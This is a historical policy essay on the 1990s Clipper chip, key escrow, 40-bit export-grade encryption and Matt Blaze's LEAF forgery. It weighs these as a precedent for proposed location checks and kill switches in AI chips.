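# The Clipper chip and 1990s encryption export controls as a warning for AI chip mandates

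## Encryption keys, export licences and controls built into chips

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications, designed the Clipper chip to encrypt telephone calls. The White House announced it on 16 April 1993. The chip would have protected calls from eavesdroppers, but the government would have kept a copy of each chip's key. In the same years, American export rules kept strong encryption out of most software that American firms sold abroad. Hardly anyone bought the chip, foreign and free software supplied the strong encryption that American firms largely could not export, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of the export limits. Both policies raise the question of whether one country can put a feature that buyers do not want into a technology that the whole world buys, without driving those buyers to other suppliers.

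Since 2025 the chip designer Nvidia and others have argued that requiring location checks or remote controls in American AI chips would make foreign customers distrust them and buy elsewhere, as customers did with Clipper and with weakened American encryption. The precedent's relevance depends on how closely AI chips resemble the encryption products of the 1990s, and above all on how easily customers can buy a comparable chip from another supplier.

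### Keys and the time it takes to guess them

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits (zeros and ones), which a mathematical procedure called an algorithm combines with the message. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, compare a good algorithm to a well-made combination lock. A burglar who cannot hear the mechanism has to try one combination after another, so the lock's strength depends on the number of combinations.

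In symmetric encryption, the sender and receiver use the same key, so they must first share it without anyone intercepting it. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way around this problem, called public-key cryptography. Each person has two linked keys, makes one public and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Two people who have never met can therefore write to each other in secret, as Kehl, Wilson and Bankston point out in *Doomed to Repeat History* (2015).

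Most products combine the two methods. Two devices use a public-key method to agree on a new symmetric key, called the session key, which encrypts a single call or website visit. An eavesdropper who obtains the session key can read that exchange, and the Clipper chip was designed to let the government recover that key. Public-key methods need much longer keys for the same protection because all known ones can be attacked faster than by guessing keys. Blaze and colleagues estimate that the keys must be at least ten times as long. Key length here means the number of bits in the symmetric key unless stated otherwise.

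Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and so doubles the work of trying them all. Suppose an attacker can test a billion keys a second:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try every key | Place in this history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 1.1 × 10¹² | about 18 minutes | usual limit for exported mass-market software |
| 56 bits | about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | about 2.3 years | Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government standard from 1977 |
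| 80 bits | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | about 38 million years | Clipper chip |

On average, the right key turns up halfway through the search, so typical times are half of these. The 16 extra bits in the second row multiply the work by 65,536, and the next 24 bits multiply it by almost 17 million.

By the mid-1990s, a billion keys a second was a modest rate. Blaze and colleagues estimated that a custom chip would cost $10 and test 200 million keys a second. Five such chips would reach a billion, but only a well-funded attacker could afford to design them and have them made in quantity. Someone with $400 could buy a card with a programmable chip and recover a 40-bit key in about five hours, at eight cents a key over the life of the card. They estimated that recovering a 56-bit key would take 19 days with $300,000 worth of programmable chips, or three hours with the same sum spent on custom chips.

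The Business Software Alliance, a trade group that campaigned against the export rules, had supported the one-day meeting that produced these estimates. But the main point about 40 bits had already been confirmed in practice. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study by a committee of the US national academies, describes how Damien Doligez, at the French institute INRIA, recovered the 40-bit key of a message to Netscape's online shop in the summer of 1995. It took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. The following January, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also took eight days, using a single $83,000 machine.

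There was no engineering reason for keys this short. Encrypting with 128 bits takes little more computing than encrypting with 40, and in many products encryption is a small part of the computing anyway.

### Encryption as a munition

The short keys were a result of arms-control law. The Arms Export Control Act allows the president to draw up a US Munitions List, which in the early 1990s covered software and devices that could keep information secret, as well as weapons. Exporting anything on the list required a licence from the State Department. *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls*, a guide by the practising trade lawyers Altman and McGlone, says the department relied almost entirely on the NSA to decide which encryption products needed a licence and which should get one.

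Goods with both civilian and military uses fell under a separate, milder regime at the Commerce Department. The State Department could take as long as it liked over an application and refuse it on grounds as general as the national interest, and no court could review the decision. Commerce had to decide within 120 days and needed specific grounds to refuse, and an exporter could challenge the decision before a judge. Exporters under the Commerce rules often needed no prior approval. The State Department could transfer a product to Commerce, a step known as commodity jurisdiction, and the software industry put much of its effort into obtaining such transfers.

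Munitions licensing was better suited to selling fighter aircraft than word processors. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, single out two obstacles. Approval took weeks or months, often longer than a business customer allowed for the whole purchase. Exporters also had to name the final customer, but software firms sold through resellers who might not know who the buyers were or might not want to say. "Export" included carrying a disk of encryption software abroad and sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague inside the United States.

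None of this restricted Americans at home, who could buy, sell and use encryption of any strength.

The rules allowed some exports of cryptography. The National Research Council lists relaxations going back to 1983, when the State Department began to license shipments to many users at once. From 1990, State could transfer mass-market software to the Commerce Department case by case. Products that only checked passwords or identities had also moved to Commerce, and the regulations came to exempt equipment for bank transactions regardless of key length. General-purpose software that kept messages and files confidential remained tightly controlled. Reason's *Code Words* (1992), a magazine report critical of the controls, therefore overstated them when it described the NSA as having effectively barred every export of cryptography until the summer of 1992.

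The turning point for that software was a deal on 17 July 1992. Mel Levine, a Democratic congressman from California, had introduced a bill to free the export of any encryption program already on general sale, and the NSA agreed to a compromise. Accounts differ on who made the deal. Reason names the Bush administration and the Software Publishers Association, while Diffie and Landau name the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security. In both accounts, mass-market programs could move to the Commerce regime if they used RC2 or RC4, two algorithms owned by RSA Data Security, with keys of no more than 40 bits.

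The State Department also capped the public-key step at 512 bits. An eavesdropper who breaks that step obtains the session key without searching for it. The program had to prevent users from altering the encryption or lengthening the keys. To prove compliance, the vendor took test data and a key from the department, ran them through the product and sent back the result. Longer keys and other algorithms still needed case-by-case approval, which banks and the foreign offices of American firms could often get but ordinary foreign customers usually could not.

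The National Research Council committee looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit limit, found none, and concluded that the figure was most likely a political compromise. The limit led to what people came to call export-grade encryption, products whose keys were deliberately shortened, typically to 40 bits, so that they could be exported.

### What the agencies wanted from weak keys

From talking to senior officials, the committee identified two purposes for the export controls. The first was to slow the spread of encryption, which intelligence officials accepted would happen and would make listening in harder. The second was to gain information and influence, since a firm that needs a licence has to show the government how its product works and will often change the design to get approval. Altman and McGlone add that, because the law left domestic use unrestricted, export control was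 the NSA's only effective means of limiting the encryption used overseas, though it did not cover products that foreigners had developed themselves.

Diffie and Landau argue that the 40-bit compromise can hardly have pleased the agencies either, even though a personal computer of 1992 could find such a key in about a month and the NSA could presumably do it much faster. Interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select a passing message for recording. While almost nobody encrypts, the fact that a message is encrypted is a reason to record it. If even a few percent of the world's traffic were encrypted, however weakly, the equipment could no longer sort it and the recordings would pile up unread.

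On this account, the agencies had more to fear from encryption turned on by default in popular software, used by millions of people who had never thought about it, than from a few determined users with strong ciphers. That explains why the rules restricted mass-market software so heavily, which was also where American firms were strongest.

### One weak version or two

A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. It could sell one product with 40-bit keys everywhere, or sell a strong version at home and a weak one abroad. Changing the key length took little programming. According to the National Research Council, most of the expense of the second option came from making, marketing and supporting two products for years. The two versions also had to work with each other, and the company had to explain the strong domestic version to foreign customers, who could see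 that they were getting less. Corporate buyers took the domestic strength as the standard and considered the exportable version weak.

Netscape, which made one of the most popular browsers, sold a boxed version in North America with 128-bit keys and offered a version that anyone could download, which stayed within the export limit. Downloading was so much easier that most American users ended up with the weak version. Microsoft prepared to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. Domestic customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the committee expected that many would not take the trouble.

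The export controls thus weakened encryption inside the United States, where the law did not restrict it. Diffie and Landau think this was much of their purpose, and write of the government's "adroit use of export control" to hold back cryptography at home. Both worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems and had long opposed the policy, so their view of the government's motives deserves some caution. There is stronger evidence for the effect itself. The National Research Council found that the controls had weakened many products on the American market, and the FBI, which had no reason to exaggerate the harm, told the Council's committee that the controls may well have slowed the spread of encryption products there.

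Demand also played a part. If enough Americans had insisted on strong encryption, firms would have found it worthwhile to build it for the home market alone. But few customers did in the early 1990s, and a mandate or restriction is much easier to sustain while buyers do not care about the feature it affects.

### Substitutes, coverage and controls in hardware

In export law, foreign availability means that buyers can get comparable products from suppliers outside the controlling country's reach. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets a demanding test for it. The foreign item must match the American one in quality, and the country subject to the control must actually be able to obtain enough of it to make the control ineffective. A product that exists only in a brochure or as a few hand-built samples would not qualify.

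When the Commerce Department decided on an export licence, it had to consider whether the product was already available abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that the arms-export law did not require this of the State Department. So as long as encryption stayed on the Munitions List, the government could forbid an American firm to sell abroad what a foreign customer could already buy from a local competitor, and the firm had no legal right to have this considered.

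For AI chips, the matching term is coverage, the share of the world's AI computing power that runs on chips subject to a given rule. Coverage measures the chips in use, while foreign availability concerns what customers could buy instead. If customers started buying from suppliers outside the rule, coverage would shrink year by year without any change in the law. If a rule applied only to new chips, its coverage would start near zero and grow only as owners added to or replaced the chips they had.

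The rules now under discussion concern hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features of a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs it) that help verify or enforce rules about the chip's location or use. One example is a check on which country a chip is in. A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable the chip remotely. A back door is a built-in way for someone other than the owner to gain access to a system or its data. Some writers use "back door" more loosely. The National Research Council glossary applies it to any aspect of a system's mechanism that an attacker can exploit to get around its security, which would include accidental flaws.

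A chip can have one of these features without the others. It could report its location without letting anyone read the owner's data or switch it off, though a chip that stopped working whenever the location check failed would come close to having a kill switch. Clipper had a back door in the narrow sense but no kill switch. Export-grade encryption had neither, but anyone with enough computing power could break it, including criminals and the customer's competitors.

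## How the Clipper chip was meant to work, 1993

The Clipper chip's back door first went into a product that AT&T had designed without one. In 1992 the company announced the TSD-3600D, a box that plugged between the base and the handset of an ordinary telephone. If both callers had the device, it digitized their speech and encrypted it with DES, the 56-bit government standard. AT&T offered it to business executives for $1,295, according to Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023).

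Officials feared that criminals would buy encryption products too. In July 1993, John Podesta, the White House staff secretary, explained why the government did not plan to simply break the encryption during wiretaps. He said that products used many kinds of encryption, that breaking it would be expensive, and that agents needed to follow calls as they happened.

Matt Blaze, who co-wrote the 1996 paper on key lengths, was then starting work at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), he recalls that the government persuaded AT&T to replace DES with the government's own chip, and agreed in return to buy a significant quantity of the new model, the TSD-3600E. AT&T recalled the DES version. FBI director William Sessions (1993) described the planned purchase in *Clipper Encryption*, a secret memo to the White House, two months before the public announcement. AT&T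 would have built 10,000 DES units by 1 April, and the government would buy 9,000 devices at about $1,000 each, half of what the FBI was paying for comparable secure telephones. The $9 million would most likely come from a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets.

The NSA's escrow plan seems to predate AT&T's device, although Blaze remembers the agency drawing it up in a hurry in response. Podesta wrote that Mykotronx, a Californian firm, had won the contract to design the chip's logic in late 1991, before AT&T's announcement. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 1994) told a Senate subcommittee that the concept had been in development for about five years. AT&T's product probably gave the project its deadline and its first customer.

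### One encrypted call

Clipper was a form of key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of an encryption key so that the authorities can obtain it. The escrow agencies held the two halves of a permanent key built into each chip, not the session keys that encrypted conversations, which changed with every call. Each call carried a copy of its session key, encrypted under the permanent key.

The system used three keys, each 80 bits long:

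| Key | How long it lasted | What it encrypted | How investigators would get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session key | one call | the speech | by decrypting the copy sent with the call |
| Unit key | the life of the chip | the session key | by combining halves from two escrow agencies |
| Family key | the life of the chip; the same in all compatible chips | the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF) | built into their decryption equipment |

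A call between two Clipper telephones would go as follows.

1. The telephones use a public-key method to agree on a session key. Each shows four characters computed from that key, and the callers can read them aloud to check that nobody in the middle has set up a separate key with each of them.
2. Each telephone passes the session key to its Clipper chip, which encrypts it under the chip's unit key.
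3. The chip adds its own 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short value for detecting errors or tampering. With the 80 bits of encrypted session key, that makes 128 bits.
4. The chip encrypts all 128 bits under the family key. The result is the LEAF.
5. The telephone sends the LEAF, together with a 64-bit starting value for the encryption.
6. The chip at the other end opens the LEAF with the family key and tests the checksum. If the test fails, it will not decrypt the call.

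Writing E with a subscript for encryption under a given key, the whole field is

LEAF = E_family( serial number, E_unit(session key), checksum ).

The system enforced escrow by having the receiving chip check the LEAF before decrypting a call. If a caller found a way to leave out the LEAF, an unmodified Clipper telephone could not decrypt what he said. The receiving chip did not have the other chip's unit key, however, so it could not check whether the encrypted session key in the LEAF was genuine. It could check only a 16-bit checksum, which depended on the session key and the starting value. Blaze confirmed this by experimenting with a card that contained a related chip. The card rejected a LEAF left over from an earlier session key, and any LEAF in which he had changed a single bit. But a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, and in 1994 he published a way to defeat the check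 by trying them.

### One wiretap

Investigators would first need legal authority for the wiretap, normally a court order. In an emergency they could start without one, but a court had to approve within 48 hours. They would then intercept the call along with its LEAF. A machine called a decrypt processor would use the family key it contained to decrypt the LEAF and read the chip's serial number. The session key inside would still be encrypted under the unit key.

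The investigators would next send the serial number to two escrow agencies and certify that they had authority for the wiretap. The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) named the agencies as NIST and a division of the Treasury. Each agency would return its half of the unit key. The investigators would combine the halves and use the unit key to decrypt the session key, which would decrypt the speech. With the unit key loaded, they could listen to later calls from that telephone live.

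Each "half" was a random number as long as the unit key. The halves were combined by exclusive-or, which writes a 1 where two bits differ and a 0 where they match, so 1010 and 0110 give 1100. To someone who holds only one half, every possible unit key remains equally likely, because exactly one second half would produce each key. Cutting the key in two would have been much weaker, because a dishonest official with 40 of the 80 bits would have had only 40 left to guess, as few as in export-grade software.

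The two halves of the unit key first came together when the chip was made. Podesta described the plan for programming each chip in a vault-like room at Mykotronx, using random numbers from both escrow agencies. Nobody could change the key once it was in the chip. NIST explained that a user who could replace it could escape the escrow.

Because the unit key was permanent, once the police had obtained it for a wiretap, it could be used to decrypt any recorded call that the chip had encrypted, before or after the tap. An industry group pointed this out in comments on the proposed standard and said a different design could prevent it. NIST replied in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) that official procedures would control the use of unit keys and that later chips could include technical limits. Investigators were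 supposed to lose the ability to decrypt when the court order expired, but with the prototype decrypt processor, someone had to end it manually.

The arrangement offered reasonable protection against one corrupt official or one stolen database, but much less against a government that chose to break its own rules, since both escrow agencies belonged to the executive branch. In June 1994 a government working group was still looking at alternatives outside the cabinet departments. The escrow agencies would not learn whose telephone was involved. This kept personal information out of their databases, but it meant they had to take the investigators' certification largely on trust. NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

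### A secret cipher in a sealed chip

The chip encrypted speech with a cipher called Skipjack, which scrambles 64 bits at a time in 32 rounds. The NSA had designed Skipjack for government use and kept its design secret. This was unusual for a product meant for the public; the design of DES, for example, had been published.

The NSA kept Skipjack secret mainly to protect the escrow. If the cipher had been published, a manufacturer could have built a telephone that used Skipjack and worked with ordinary Clipper telephones, but sent a LEAF from which nobody could recover the key. Its owner would have had the NSA's encryption without giving the government a way to decrypt the calls. Podesta gave two other reasons: publication would have given hostile governments and groups a very strong cipher, and the NSA classified every algorithm it designed for defence systems.

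Keeping the cipher secret required special hardware, because every customer would own a chip containing it and could cut the chip open. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) therefore required chips "highly resistant to reverse engineering", so that nobody could extract or alter the cipher, the keys or the serial number. NIST reported an estimate that one version of the chip would resist a specialised laboratory spending $1 million to $4 million for one to four years. That would stop a hobbyist or a small firm, but hardly a foreign intelligence service. Software would have been cheaper and easier to distribute, but NIST knew of no secure way to build escrow into a program that users could change.

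Customers had to trust Skipjack, the chip's secret cipher, even though independent cryptographers could not study it. Fifteen industry organisations and 193 individuals raised this concern in their comments on the standard. The White House had anticipated the problem and arranged for outside experts to examine the cipher.

Five accepted: Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of BBN, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif. Their *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) presented three conclusions on 28 July, five weeks after they first met.

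The first concerned guessing Skipjack's key, which is 24 bits longer than that of DES. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, each halving offsets one extra bit, so after 36 years (24 × 1.5) searching for a Skipjack key would cost what searching for a DES key cost in 1993. They also imagined a machine with 1.2 billion one-dollar chips that might try every key in a year.

They next looked for attacks much faster than trying every key and found no significant risk of one. Finally, they concluded that Skipjack's strength did not depend on keeping its design secret, because an attacker who knew the whole design would still have to search for the key. They thought disclosing the design would harm law enforcement and national security but would not expose anyone's calls.

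The review was useful but limited. The reviewers wrote that a full evaluation would take many years of labour, and that they had concentrated on how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. They also ran their own tests, at the NSA and with help from its staff. One of the reviewers, Maher, was also working on the chip's use in AT&T's telephone device. The review covered only the cipher. Parts of the system were still being designed, so the reviewers left the rest, including the LEAF and the escrow agencies, to a final report. Blaze found a weakness in the LEAF in 1994.

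Public evidence on Skipjack's security came only after the government published the cipher on 24 June 1998. Within about a week, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998), in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*, had broken a version that left out three of its 320 exclusive-or operations, in about a million steps. They had not broken Skipjack itself, so the reviewers' main finding still stood, but the security margin looks thinner than their report implied.

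### A voluntary standard with official backing

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), which announced Clipper on 16 April, described it as part of a "voluntary program". The president's directive, summarised in the White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993), told the attorney general to "request" that manufacturers of communications equipment with encryption install the chip, but they were free to refuse. To encourage adoption, the government relied on its own purchases, a federal standard and the export rules.

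The government's purchases started with AT&T's telephones. Podesta explained in his July answers that private customers had previously bought secure products that existed because the government had ordered them or set a standard for them, and the administration hoped they would do so again. Large federal orders would lower prices and give firms that dealt with the government a reason to buy compatible telephones. He expected the "vast majority" to choose Clipper because it would be strong, convenient and easy to find in shops.

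The directive called for a federal standard within six months, but the Escrowed Encryption Standard was not approved until February 1994, almost ten months later. It covered sensitive but unclassified voice, fax and computer data sent over the telephone system, and its use was voluntary, even for federal agencies. DES remained a federal standard, but agencies would no longer need a formal waiver from it to buy escrowed equipment, and they could now write key escrow into their purchasing requirements. NIST expected them to buy Clipper devices gradually, as old equipment wore out.

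Export was the strongest inducement for manufacturers because the rules on other encryption were so strict. At first the White House promised only case-by-case licences for American companies that wanted to protect their own communications abroad. On 4 February 1994, the State Department announced that manufacturers could export key-escrow products with few restrictions, according to Bruce Odessey of the government's news service. Controls on other encryption stayed, although the department simplified some of the licensing. Blaze calls this arrangement a carrot next to the stick of arms control. Escrowed products could use 80-bit keys, while the usual limit for mass-market software was still 40 bits.

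Clipper itself was therefore not a mandate, since no law or regulation obliged anyone to make, buy or use the chip. But anyone who did use it had to accept escrow, with no exemptions, and anyone who wanted to export strong encryption without escrow needed a licence that the government could refuse. AT&T's change of plan also shows that a voluntary programme can remove an alternative from the market if the government makes a large enough offer to the right company. Customers were free to turn Clipper down, and their later refusal is good evidence that they did not want escrow, but much weaker evidence of what they would have done if every available telephone had included it.

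### Why critics expected compulsion

Commenters on the standard pointed out that, because the plan was voluntary, criminals were unlikely to choose a telephone that the police could tap. Podesta accepted that some people would buy other products, and that others would encrypt a message with something else before Clipper encrypted it again. NIST admitted that nobody could detect such double encryption without first removing the Clipper layer. The administration was counting on Clipper becoming the ordinary way to encrypt a telephone call, so that many criminals would use it without thinking because it was convenient.

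The FBI took a harder line in its own working papers. Ten days after his memo on AT&T, Sessions sent the White House a second paper, from a group drawn from the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department. In *Encryption*, Sessions (1993) told the White House that technical solutions would work only if every encryption product contained them, and that this required "legislation mandating the use of Government approved encryption products". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, later obtained the secret paper under the Freedom of Information Act. EPIC argues in *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s* that such documents prove conclusively that the FBI believed Clipper-type encryption had to be compulsory. They are strong evidence of the FBI's position, but they do not show that the president had agreed to a ban.

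In public, the White House at first left open the option of restricting stronger encryption by law. When asked about such restrictions in April 1993, it called the issue a "fundamental policy question" for its review. It said that it was not proposing to prohibit stronger encryption, but also that not every American had a right to an unbreakable commercial product.

By July the administration had gone further, with Podesta promising that it would not propose new laws to limit the use of encryption. His answers were reprinted in *Answers to Clipper Questions* (1993), which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group, prepared for its members. He reasoned that purchases and standards "may be sufficient" to make escrowed encryption the easiest kind to get, so it would be imprudent to take the "far more drastic step" of regulating private encryption. That reason would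 no longer hold if customers chose something else.

Five industry organisations and 200 individuals asked for guarantees that the standard was not a first step towards prohibiting other encryption. EFF had collected and forwarded most of the comments, so the total reflects its organising as well as how widespread the worry was. NIST repeated in reply that the standard was voluntary and that the administration planned no legislation. A few days after the February 1994 announcements, EFF's director Jerry Berman (1994) warned supporters in *EFF Wants YOU!* that the administration meant to make Clipper a national standard "on every front".

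The critics could also point to a 1991 bill introduced by Joe Biden, then a senator, which declared that telecommunications companies "shall ensure" government access to their equipment (McCullagh, 2015, *The Feds Want a Back Door Into Your Computer. Again*). In 1997, after Clipper had failed, a House committee approved a bill that would have outlawed encryption without a back door.

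## Why the Clipper chip found no buyers, 1993–1995

Opposition to the Clipper chip began within weeks of the announcement. According to Kehl and colleagues, only two of the 320 comments NIST received on the proposed standard in 1993 were positive. One came from Motorola, which made secure telephones, and the other from a computer science professor at Georgetown University. In March 1994, a CNN/Time poll found that 80 percent of Americans opposed the chip. A petition against it drew more than 50,000 signatures, at a time when few people were online.

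These numbers are better evidence of how well the opponents organised than of the market. Of the 298 comments NIST received from industry and individuals, 225 came through the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and more than 80 percent made points that EFF had also made. Several federal agencies wrote only to say they had no comment, so the other 318 were not all hostile. Few of the people who answered the poll or signed the petition were probably thinking of buying a $1,295 telephone attachment. The opposition of computer and telephone companies mattered more, because they would have had to put the chip into their products.

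### Objections and replies

In the spring of 1993, twenty-six of the largest computer companies criticised the plan's economics through their trade association. One of them, AT&T, had already agreed to sell Clipper telephones.

The companies' main worry was foreign sales. Eight industry organisations and 28 individuals told NIST that the standard would make American hardware and software less competitive abroad. NIST replied that manufacturers were free to make other encryption products, but conceded that export controls might limit foreign sales of those products, which was much of the companies' complaint.

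Commenters also objected that only one company made the chip. Mykotronx designed it and VLSI Technology manufactured it, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*, so a telephone maker could not shop around or turn to another supplier in a shortage. NIST said it would approve other manufacturers that met the security requirements. Four industry organisations and 17 individuals said that the standard met no user need. NIST answered that Skipjack, the chip's cipher, was much stronger than DES. That was true, but users could have had a cipher stronger than DES without escrow.

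Cryptographers objected to the principle of key escrow as well as the chip's design. In testimony to Congress in May 1993, Whitfield Diffie argued that public-key cryptography had freed people from having to trust a third party with their keys, and that escrow would bring this weakness back. In January 1994, more than three dozen cryptographers, security experts and privacy advocates, including Diffie and Martin Hellman, asked the White House to abandon the plan.

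Dorothy Denning, one of the five outside reviewers of Skipjack, became the chip's most prominent academic defender. Kehl and colleagues report that she had joined the review to address suspicions that the NSA was keeping the cipher secret to hide weaknesses in it. The reviewers found none, which reasonably answered that suspicion, but Diffie's objection would have applied even to a perfect cipher.

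Civil-liberties groups such as EFF and EPIC objected most to the government holding the keys. Ten industry organisations and 199 individuals told NIST that the system might infringe on individual rights, and some said the government could not act as an independent escrow agent. Denning replied that escrow struck a balance between personal privacy and the good of society. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief counsel, defended the chip in a *Wired* article titled "Don't Worry Be Happy" and took questions online. NIST's official answer was that the standard did not broaden the government's access to private communications, because every interception would still need legal authority.

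That answer could satisfy only people who already trusted the government to obey the law. NIST had also made trust harder by asking for comments before anyone had named the escrow agencies or published their procedures. Nineteen of the 22 industry organisations complained about the missing details, as did seven federal ones, and a member of NIST's advisory board called the notice "content-free". NIST replied that the technical standard did not depend on who held the keys, but that was probably what a customer deciding whether to buy the telephone most needed to know.

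The defenders had a better argument when they compared Clipper with ordinary telephones. As the National Research Council pointed out, most calls had no encryption, and someone with a pair of alligator clips could listen in from the basement of an apartment building. A Clipper telephone gave its owner far more privacy than that, but less than an equally strong telephone without escrow, because the escrow procedures could fail or officials could abuse them. In *Big Brother Calling*, a short review for *Wired*, Garfinkel (1995) similarly advised buyers that the device might suit people who worried about crooks, corporate spies or foreign governments, but not people who worried about their own government.

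### Blaze's false LEAFs

In June 1994, the *New York Times* reported on its front page that Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, had found a way around the Clipper chip's key escrow. He had been working with hardware from the NSA. After some of the agency's staff briefed Bell Laboratories on key escrow, Blaze and a colleague posted their notes online with the NSA's permission. A week later the NSA invited him to its headquarters and gave him samples of a newer device, a card (first called Tessera, later Fortezza) for encrypting e-mail and files on a personal computer. The card's Capstone chip included all the functions of a Clipper chip, and Blaze could write software that sent data straight to it.

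In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, Blaze (1994) looked for ways to use the cipher without sending a Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF) that the government could use. The receiving chip can test only the LEAF's 16-bit checksum, so a random 128-bit string has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A sender could therefore try random strings until one passed.

1. The sender's card agrees on a session key with the other device and generates a starting value.
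2. The sender's software makes up a random 128-bit string and hands it to the sender's own card, as if it were a LEAF that had just arrived.
3. The card rejects almost every string, and the software keeps trying until the card accepts one.
4. The software sends that string in place of the real LEAF. The receiving chip accepts it and decrypts the message.

Investigators who decrypted the false LEAF with the family key would find a valid checksum. But the serial number and the encrypted session key would be random bits, so the investigators would not know which unit key to request, and no unit key would give them the session key.

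Each trial on the prototype card took about 38 milliseconds, so the average search would take 65,536 × 0.038 seconds, or about 42 minutes. Because the trials are independent, more than a third of searches would take longer than that. Sixty cards running in parallel would bring the average below 45 seconds. Blaze built the attack into a simple program for encrypting stored files, where the delay hardly mattered because the search ran in the background.

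A delay of 42 minutes would make the attack useless for telephone calls. The caller could not do the search beforehand, because the two telephones agree on a new session key for each call. Blaze also described a method that needed no search. If both parties had modified their equipment, the receiver's device could generate a LEAF and feed it to its own chip, so the sender would not have to send one. This would work almost immediately, but a wiretapper could notice that the LEAF was missing.

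The flaw defeated only the government's access, which was the reason the government had developed the system. It did not help anyone read a Clipper user's messages, and in Blaze's view it even made users somewhat safer, because it removed the LEAF as a possible route of attack.

NIST published a reply on 2 June 1994 and then a technical fact sheet. Ferguson (1994) forwarded both to a mailing list in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*. In the reply, NIST quoted Blaze's statements that the attack did not affect users' security and was too slow for telephone calls. NIST added that anyone who wanted to avoid wiretaps would choose something simpler, such as a telephone without escrow or a second layer of encryption.

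According to the fact sheet, the designers had known about the weakness and accepted it. Communications engineers in industry did not want a checksum, because a bad line could damage the LEAF and stop a legitimate call. They agreed to one if the LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The session key and serial number left 16 of those bits for the checksum. NIST said the production version of the card already had extra safeguards.

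NIST was largely right about telephone calls, but the standard also covered faxes, and Blaze thought the delay might be acceptable for those. NIST was also correct about simpler alternatives, though in raising them it came close to conceding the critics' argument that criminals would not rely on Clipper. The limit of 128 bits was a weaker excuse. Blaze pointed out that the LEAF could carry 64 bits of the session key instead of all 80, which would make room for a 32-bit checksum. Investigators would have to guess the missing 16 bits, which would take a few seconds with suitable hardware. A forger with one card would need about five years on average.

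An AT&T spokesman told CyberWire Dispatch (1994), an online newsletter, that the findings concerned possible future products and not the Clipper standard, because a telephone user could not access the LEAF. For *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, Frankel and Yung (1995) tested the type of Clipper chip used in AT&T's telephone, mounting it on a laboratory board. They found that one chip could send messages with a LEAF taken from another, which criminals could use to make investigators request an innocent person's key.

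Frankel and Yung also improved Blaze's method for two parties who had both modified their equipment. Each would send a well-formed LEAF for a different session key, so a wiretapper would see nothing missing. This would work during a live call, even with a longer checksum. Few people could alter their telephones this way, but the weakness was clearly in the Clipper design, not just in one prototype card.

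### Who bought the telephones

Only AT&T ever sold a complete Clipper product, and it also sold versions of the same box without escrow. Blaze's photo caption *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* gives the key lengths below.

| Model | Encryption | Key escrow | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | DES, 56 bits | no | few; AT&T recalled it after the Clipper announcement |
| E | Clipper, 80 bits | yes | mainly the US government |
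| F | proprietary cipher, 40 bits | no | mainly foreign customers |
| P | proprietary cipher, 56 bits | no | for the American market, since it was not exportable |
| S | Clipper, F and P | only when it used Clipper | mostly government customers, according to AT&T |

By early 1996 AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 units of all kinds, according to the National Research Council. A higher count puts sales at about 17,000 by the autumn of 1995. The FBI bought 9,000 Clipper models, more than half of either total. All other customers bought at most about 8,000 units, mostly export models that went to Venezuela and several Middle Eastern countries. When Garfinkel reviewed the S model in the autumn of 1995, AT&T told him that its customers had so far been mostly federal, state and local governments.

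Most of the telephones the government bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years, according to Blaze's caption. Podesta had expected large federal orders to draw in private customers, starting with firms that needed to talk to the government securely. But a secure call needs a device at each end, so the telephones in storage could not draw in those customers.

AT&T then turned to the mobile market. In November 1995 it agreed with Cycomm, another manufacturer, to develop a Clipper-compatible attachment for a popular line of Motorola cellular telephones. The National Research Council expected the attachment to go on sale in the second quarter of 1996, but according to Crypto Museum, Clipper was defunct by that year.

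### Foreign customers and keys in Washington

Most of the evidence about foreign opinion comes from predictions by Americans. One government organisation, two industry organisations and seven individuals told NIST that other countries would not accept the technology while its algorithm was secret. The National Research Council thought it "highly unlikely" that foreign governments would buy Clipper devices for their own secure communications, because the United States had announced that it could decrypt them.

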